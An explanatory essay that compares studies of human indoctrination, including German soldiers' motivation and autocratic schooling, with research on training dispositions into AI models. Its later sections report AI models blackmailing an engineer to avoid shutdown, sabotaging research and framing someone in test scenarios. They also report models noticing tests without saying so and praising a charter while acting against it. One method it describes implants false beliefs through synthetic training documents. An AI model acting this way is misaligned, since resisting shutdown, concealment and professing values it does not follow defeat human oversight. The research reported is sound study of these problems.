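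The executions for desertion make it harder to attribute German soldiers' willingness to fight to ideology, because men who expect to be shot for deserting may fight regardless of what they believe. Many also feared Soviet revenge for German atrocities. Soldiers' letters are imperfect evidence of belief, since censors read some of them and soldiers wanted to justify themselves to their families. Christoph Rass's study of the 253rd Infantry Division suggests that comradeship lasted longer than Bartov thought, partly because the army drew replacements from the same region and returned wounded men to their old units.

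Secret recordings capture more private conversations. British and American intelligence bugged the cells of German prisoners, and Sönke Neitzel and Harald Welzer analysed the transcripts in *Soldaten* (2011). The men often talked about weapons, killing and doing their job well, but said little about ideology. Neitzel and Welzer concluded that military values mattered more than Nazi doctrine. However, people may not discuss beliefs that everyone around them takes for granted, and many prisoners did express faith in Hitler.

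Unlike the research above, *Propaganda and Combat Motivation* (Benjamin Barber and Charles Miller, 2019) compares soldiers who had more exposure to propaganda with similar soldiers who had less. It links soldiers' military records to radio reception in the places they came from. Men from places with better reception of Nazi broadcasts were more likely to win decorations for bravery. This is some of the best evidence that propaganda affected behaviour that carried personal risk.

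However, men from cities, where reception was better, may have had different training or postings. To receive a medal, a soldier needs an opportunity to earn it and an officer willing to recommend him. The broadcasts may also have done more to make men admire soldierly courage than to make them love the regime.

Winning medals is better evidence of loyalty than staying at one's post. In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Arturas Rozenas, Roya Talibova and Yuri Zhukov used Red Army records to show that soldiers from places that had suffered more repression under Stalin were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to desert or surrender, but won fewer decorations for bravery. Fear could evidently keep men fighting without making them take the initiative. A low desertion rate is therefore poor evidence of loyalty in an army that punishes deserters severely.

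### Indoctrination in schools and protest

Most citizens never have to fight for a regime, but they may have a chance to protest against it. Tetteh and Edgell compared protest in 97 autocracies between 1950 and 2019 with V-Indoc's scores for indoctrination potential in schools. They measured protest mainly by expert ratings of the size and frequency of demonstrations. Their analysis tracked changes within each country over time and adjusted for education, repression, economic growth and other influences.

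Indoctrination potential had no clear relationship with the overall amount of demonstrating. But the model predicts that as indoctrination potential rises from its lowest to its highest level, the score for pro-democracy demonstrations falls by 23 per cent and the score for pro-autocracy demonstrations nearly doubles. Few countries change that much. A rise of one standard deviation in indoctrination potential goes with a fall of only about an eighth of a standard deviation in the pro-democracy score and a rise of about three tenths in the pro-autocracy score.

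More schooling was associated with more pro-democracy demonstrations. In the same model, moving from the least to the most indoctrination would offset the increase associated with about six extra years of average schooling. But Yuhua Wang, who studied the expansion of Chinese universities, found little support for the idea that education undermines authoritarian rule.

The link between indoctrination and pro-democracy protest loses statistical significance when Tetteh and Edgell leave out Russia, and also when they look at year-to-year changes in indoctrination. The link with pro-autocracy demonstrations remains significant in both checks. Indoctrination is also negatively related to organised campaigns against the regime, another measure of resistance. But when the researchers replaced the expert scores with a record of laws requiring ideological training, this relationship was clear only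 for non-violent campaigns.

Governments that tighten control of schools often tighten control of other parts of society too, and the adjustment for repression may not fully account for this. Unrest can also lead to indoctrination. Tetteh and Edgell cite research showing that Chile expanded primary schools in rebel provinces after the civil war of 1859 to teach obedience. They state that their results don't establish causation.

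Even if indoctrination reduces protest, the reason could be belief, fear or the expectation that nobody else will turn up. Tetteh and Edgell didn't try to separate these explanations. Attendance at rallies is also hard to interpret, because officials may reward people for going or punish them for staying at home. A ruler may not care why citizens stay quiet until a crisis, when those who did so only out of fear may behave very differently from those who believed.

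### Finding loyalty that is more than compliance

Sincere loyalty should lead people to make sacrifices for a regime even when it can't punish or reward them. To attribute that loyalty to indoctrination, researchers also need to compare these people with similar people who weren't taught the same things. Few studies have both kinds of evidence. Cantoni and colleagues had a good comparison but found little effect on political behaviour. Party membership did increase later, but membership brought career benefits. The German soldiers made enormous sacrifices, but they did so under threat of execution.

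Fouka's study of German-Americans gives the clearest example of a school policy changing people's willingness to make sacrifices, but the policy backfired. The ban on German lessons made men less likely to volunteer for the army. Secret votes can also help show whether professed loyalty is sincere, especially when a regime is losing its power to punish, as in Ukraine in 1991.

China's new textbooks reached different provinces in different years, which makes a stronger test possible. The army relies largely on volunteers and recruits many students, so researchers with enlistment records could check whether more people from each province volunteered after the books arrived. They would have to allow for local wages and the benefits the army offers recruits. Applications for dangerous postings with no extra pay would be stronger evidence of sincere loyalty than enlistment alone.

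## What the human evidence suggests about dispositions trained into AI models

Researchers can train identical copies of an AI model on different material and compare what the copies do afterwards, which nobody could do with schoolchildren. The results bear on questions that also arise in research on indoctrination, such as whether teaching survives later influences and whether it changes actions as well as answers. But almost none of the research on AI models compares them with indoctrinated people, so most of the parallels are inferences from separate findings, and some are better supported than others.

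### How models acquire dispositions

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it continues a piece of text. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. They adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. The quantity they try to reduce is the loss:

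loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 10 per cent, the loss is about 2.3, and at 50 per cent it is about 0.7. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, from a socialist pamphlet to a free-market one, but it has no settled character.

Developers then train the model towards the conduct they want. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example conversations in which an assistant behaves well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Some developers also train the model on documents that describe its intended character or rules, often before these two stages. This training gives the model dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act or answer in certain ways.

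### State propaganda in the training text

Some governments already influence models through pretraining, probably without intending to. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched 189 million Chinese-language documents in a public training dataset for long passages that also appear in state-coordinated media. These media were newspaper articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department and articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They found matches in 1.64 per cent of the documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this material in the dataset.

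Waight and colleagues gave a small open model, Llama 2, extra pretraining on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. This percentage doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers became. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web pages had smaller effects in the same direction. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text before, so there was little to offset the articles, and a commercial model might change less.

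Nine research assistants compared the commercial model GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time, but only about half the time when the questions were not about China. Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there. Compared with their answers in English, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the regime in countries where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and people who write in a language may like their government for reasons unrelated to propaganda, but the experiment with scripted articles makes propaganda a plausible part of the explanation.

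Regulation is another possible cause. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests that differed only in the country involved. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They were especially likely to refuse to help organise collective action, even when it was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found that China's internet censors also target collective action more than criticism.

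Liu and colleagues caution that their experiments can't show whether regulation caused the refusals. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin influences its training text, languages and moderation policies all at once. These causes are therefore hard to separate.

### Building on what is already there

Nazi teaching had its largest effect in places where antisemitism was already strong. Models show a similar pattern with facts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the one Waight and colleagues used. Some were plausible, such as a golfer having turned down a move to a rival league. Others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

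The most successful method was to generate 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true, and to train the model on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Slocum and colleagues then measured what they call belief depth by checking whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. For instance, they trained one model on documents that gave 450°F instead of 350°F as the usual temperature for baking cakes, then asked it to write software for an oven.

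Models usually kept to the plausible false claims they were trained on through four rounds of argument with another model, and even when the instructions warned that their training had included something false. They abandoned absurd claims more easily. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

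Slocum and colleagues say their results about facts may not extend to values. Research on Claude, Anthropic's model, is more relevant to dispositions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model could achieve its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that when a model's safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, partly from science fiction.

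In one test, a model was also trained on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

The parallel therefore holds loosely, since new training works better when it fits what the model has already learned. But the reasons may be quite different. An implanted fact may be fragile because a great deal of earlier text contradicts it, whereas the Nazis' success in antisemitic towns may have depended on zealous local teachers. Developers can also change what a model has learned before new training, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their stories, but the Nazis could not change a town's history.

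### Reasons and drilled answers

There is little human evidence that pupils who learn the reasons for a doctrine hold it more firmly than pupils who only learn to repeat it, though this seems plausible. Chinese captors in Korea made prisoners discuss lectures until they gave acceptable answers, and gained much cooperation but few converts. However, no group of prisoners received a fuller explanation under the same conditions, so this doesn't show that drilling was the reason so few converted.

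Kutasov and colleagues ran the missing comparison on AI models. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three fictional scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Size of training set | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
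| Refusing in similar scenarios and explaining the ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

The result for advice is the most striking because its training examples looked least like the tests. They were ordinary conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the model only advised. The copy trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than the copies trained on scenarios similar to the tests. Training on similar scenarios may therefore make a model look safer than it is, much as an exam in ideology can overstate how well a government has indoctrinated its students.

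But the reasons may not fully explain the result. Claude wrote the advice by drafting each answer and then revising it to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. The quality of the answers evidently mattered a great deal, and the explanations may have worked by giving the model more detailed examples to imitate.

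Other research is mixed on how well such training carries over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. By contrast, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team and Kutasov's both work at Anthropic, so the disagreement is within one company.

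Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested whether describing a rule is enough to make a model follow it. They invented a charter of seven rules for choosing which ship to send on a trading run. They trained models on documents about all seven rules, then on examples that required only five of them. One model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the other two rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a copy not trained on the charter documents. A Gemma model improved less, from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' examples of those two rules with general descriptions.

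Explanations and descriptions seem to help models but work best when combined with examples, and Kutasov and colleagues recommend combining them. The human studies did not predict this result, but they are consistent with it. The result also does not show that a government would win more loyal citizens by explaining its doctrine, because a pupil who understands the reasons may find them unconvincing.

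### What later influences undo

Neundorf and Pop-Eleches' account of competing socialisation holds that what people keep of a regime's teaching depends partly on what they meet afterwards. Later training matters a great deal in models too. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have a kind of elasticity, which pulls them back towards their pretrained behaviour when developers train them further. Their theory treats a model as a system for compressing text. It predicts that a small amount of new training will worsen the model's fit to each earlier set of text in inverse proportion to that set's size:

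size of pretraining text × loss of fit to it ≈ size of alignment text × loss of fit to it

If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the alignment text, the model's fit to the alignment text worsens about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

Ji and colleagues tested this by training two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models given the most training on safe answers were the safest at first, but their safety fell fastest and they ended up less safe than the others. The decline then levelled off, apparently because the models were already close to their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples, and argues that those furthest from the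 aligned model's own predictions cause the most reversion.

The evidence for an inherent pull back to pretraining is less conclusive than it looks. The later training in this experiment was deliberately unsafe, so the result shows that opposite training works quickly, which could happen without any such pull. In another test, Ji and colleagues found that training a model back towards an earlier stage produced a lower loss than training it forward. But the earlier stage's answers may have been easier to predict, which would also lower the loss. The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have now.

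Baines and colleagues show more clearly how easily later training can override a disposition. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the shipping charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Another copy had the same training, except that 164 of the examples favoured profit over the charter. It followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. The effect was smaller in a model trained on documents about profit, where 164 examples favouring the charter cut profit-maximising choices from 92 to 46 per cent.

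Those 164 examples were just 2 per cent of the final stage's total, but they alone showed which motive should take priority, since the other 8,028 fitted both. That makes the reversal less surprising, but it is still a warning to developers, whose later training may contain similar unintended flaws. Baines and colleagues note that companies may use better methods than theirs, which they had to base on public information.

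Kutasov and colleagues, on the other hand, found that the benefits of their constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible because their reinforcement learning was aimed at making the model less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Neither experiment shows what happens when a developer mixes a lot of supportive training with a little conflicting training, which may be the usual situation.

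This is the strongest of the four parallels, but it provides little evidence about how long a trained disposition lasts. East German men's attitudes survived more than 25 years in a society that contradicted much of what they had learned at school, while 164 conflicting examples reversed the model's choices. Time alone also doesn't change a model's weights. A disposition persists in a model if it survives further training, and it could last indefinitely if nobody retrains the model.

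### Display and conviction

People who live under dictatorships may misrepresent their real views (preference falsification), so what they profess can be a poor guide to what they would do. Models' statements can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. After the 164 conflicting examples, Baines and colleagues' model mostly chose profit, but in conversation it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the copy that still followed it.

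Baines and colleagues also varied the price of the ship that the charter required. As the price rose, the copy without conflicting examples kept choosing that ship, while the copy with them chose it less and less often. The test is loosely similar to asking whether citizens will make sacrifices for a regime, although the model lost nothing, because the price was only a number in a fictional problem.

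Kutasov and colleagues found a further sign of a gap. Models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Slocum and colleagues found that a model would use a false fact stated only in its instructions, but often abandoned it when challenged.

The practical lesson from the human studies applies well to AI models. Researchers should test what a model does when its trained principle is inconvenient, and not rely on what it says it values. Preference falsification, the explanation for the human findings, applies much less well because it requires a private opinion and a motive for hiding it. The shipping model may have had neither, since the conflicting examples trained it to choose ships differently without changing how it talked about the charter.

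### Childhood, family and private life

Much of the human evidence concerns influences that are not known to affect models. The impressionable years hypothesis, for example, depends on how people's openness to new attitudes changes with age. Models are trained in stages, but nobody has shown that they pass through a comparable impressionable period. Developers can also return to a copy of a model saved before any stage and train it differently, which is impossible with a person.

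Another difference is that a model has no family to counteract its training. Parents may have caused much of the backlash against the ban on German in American schools by putting more effort into passing on their culture. Ji and colleagues' rebound looks rather like a backlash, since more safe training led to a steeper fall, but their explanation is based on quantities of text and doesn't involve resentment.

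Some writers describe training as forming a character. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, portrays Anthropic's constitution as an attempt to build a person. Kutasov and colleagues included good "mental health" in their stories because models' knowledge of characters draws heavily on human psychology. Since models learn from human writing, some human patterns may well reappear in them. But a model could write convincingly like someone who had a happy childhood even if nothing in its training worked the way a childhood does.

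### Retraining, copying and inspection

Developers have far more control over a model than any government has over its citizens, starting with the text it is trained on. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a model for European languages filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training text. They removed some Russian-language material by topic, because Russian law suppresses dissenting views on subjects such as LGBT rights. Waight and colleagues' results suggest that such filtering will miss some propaganda, but no school system can filter what its students see nearly as thoroughly.

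Retraining is also fast. The AI agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment trained the target model for about half an hour on a single processor each time they tried a new method. The Allies had no similarly fast way to retrain Germans in 1945. But whoever controls the weights can remove good dispositions as easily as bad ones.

Being able to copy a model makes cause and effect easier to establish, but it also changes what a percentage means. About 10 per cent of Germans born in the 1930s were committed antisemites, and most of the others would not have given antisemitic answers if asked the same questions again. If a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of trials, the same weights produced both the good and the bad behaviour, and every copy has the same tendency. A government whose teaching fails with some pupils still has the others, but a developer has no unaffected copies of the model to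 use instead.

Researchers can also look inside a model, though what they see is hard to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description presumably contains much of the relevant information. Using this method, they found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to recognise that it was being tested but did not mention it, whereas a list experiment cannot show what an individual person leaves unsaid.

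The method doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so researchers need to check them in other ways. Slocum and colleagues' internal tests also failed to distinguish the most plausible false facts from true ones. Inspection is becoming more important because a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

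### Loyalty to a state and fidelity to a developer

The human studies mostly measure attitudes to governments, nations and minorities, whereas developers usually want a model that helps its users, behaves ethically and doesn't undermine human oversight. These aims can conflict, and none of them is the same as devotion to the developer. In Kutasov and colleagues' tests, a model passes if it refrains from blackmail or sabotage whatever goal its instructions set, which is closer to having scruples than to being loyal. Baines and colleagues measured obedience to an invented shipping charter. Neither study shows whether a model would side with its developer or its user if the two were in conflict.

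Waight and colleagues' research comes closest to the human studies because it measures how favourably models describe a government. Yet the same model may describe that government warmly in Chinese and more critically in English. A bilingual person who did this might be hiding an opinion from one audience, but the simpler explanation for a model is that it learned from different texts in the two languages. It may have no single attitude behind its answers that could be called loyal.
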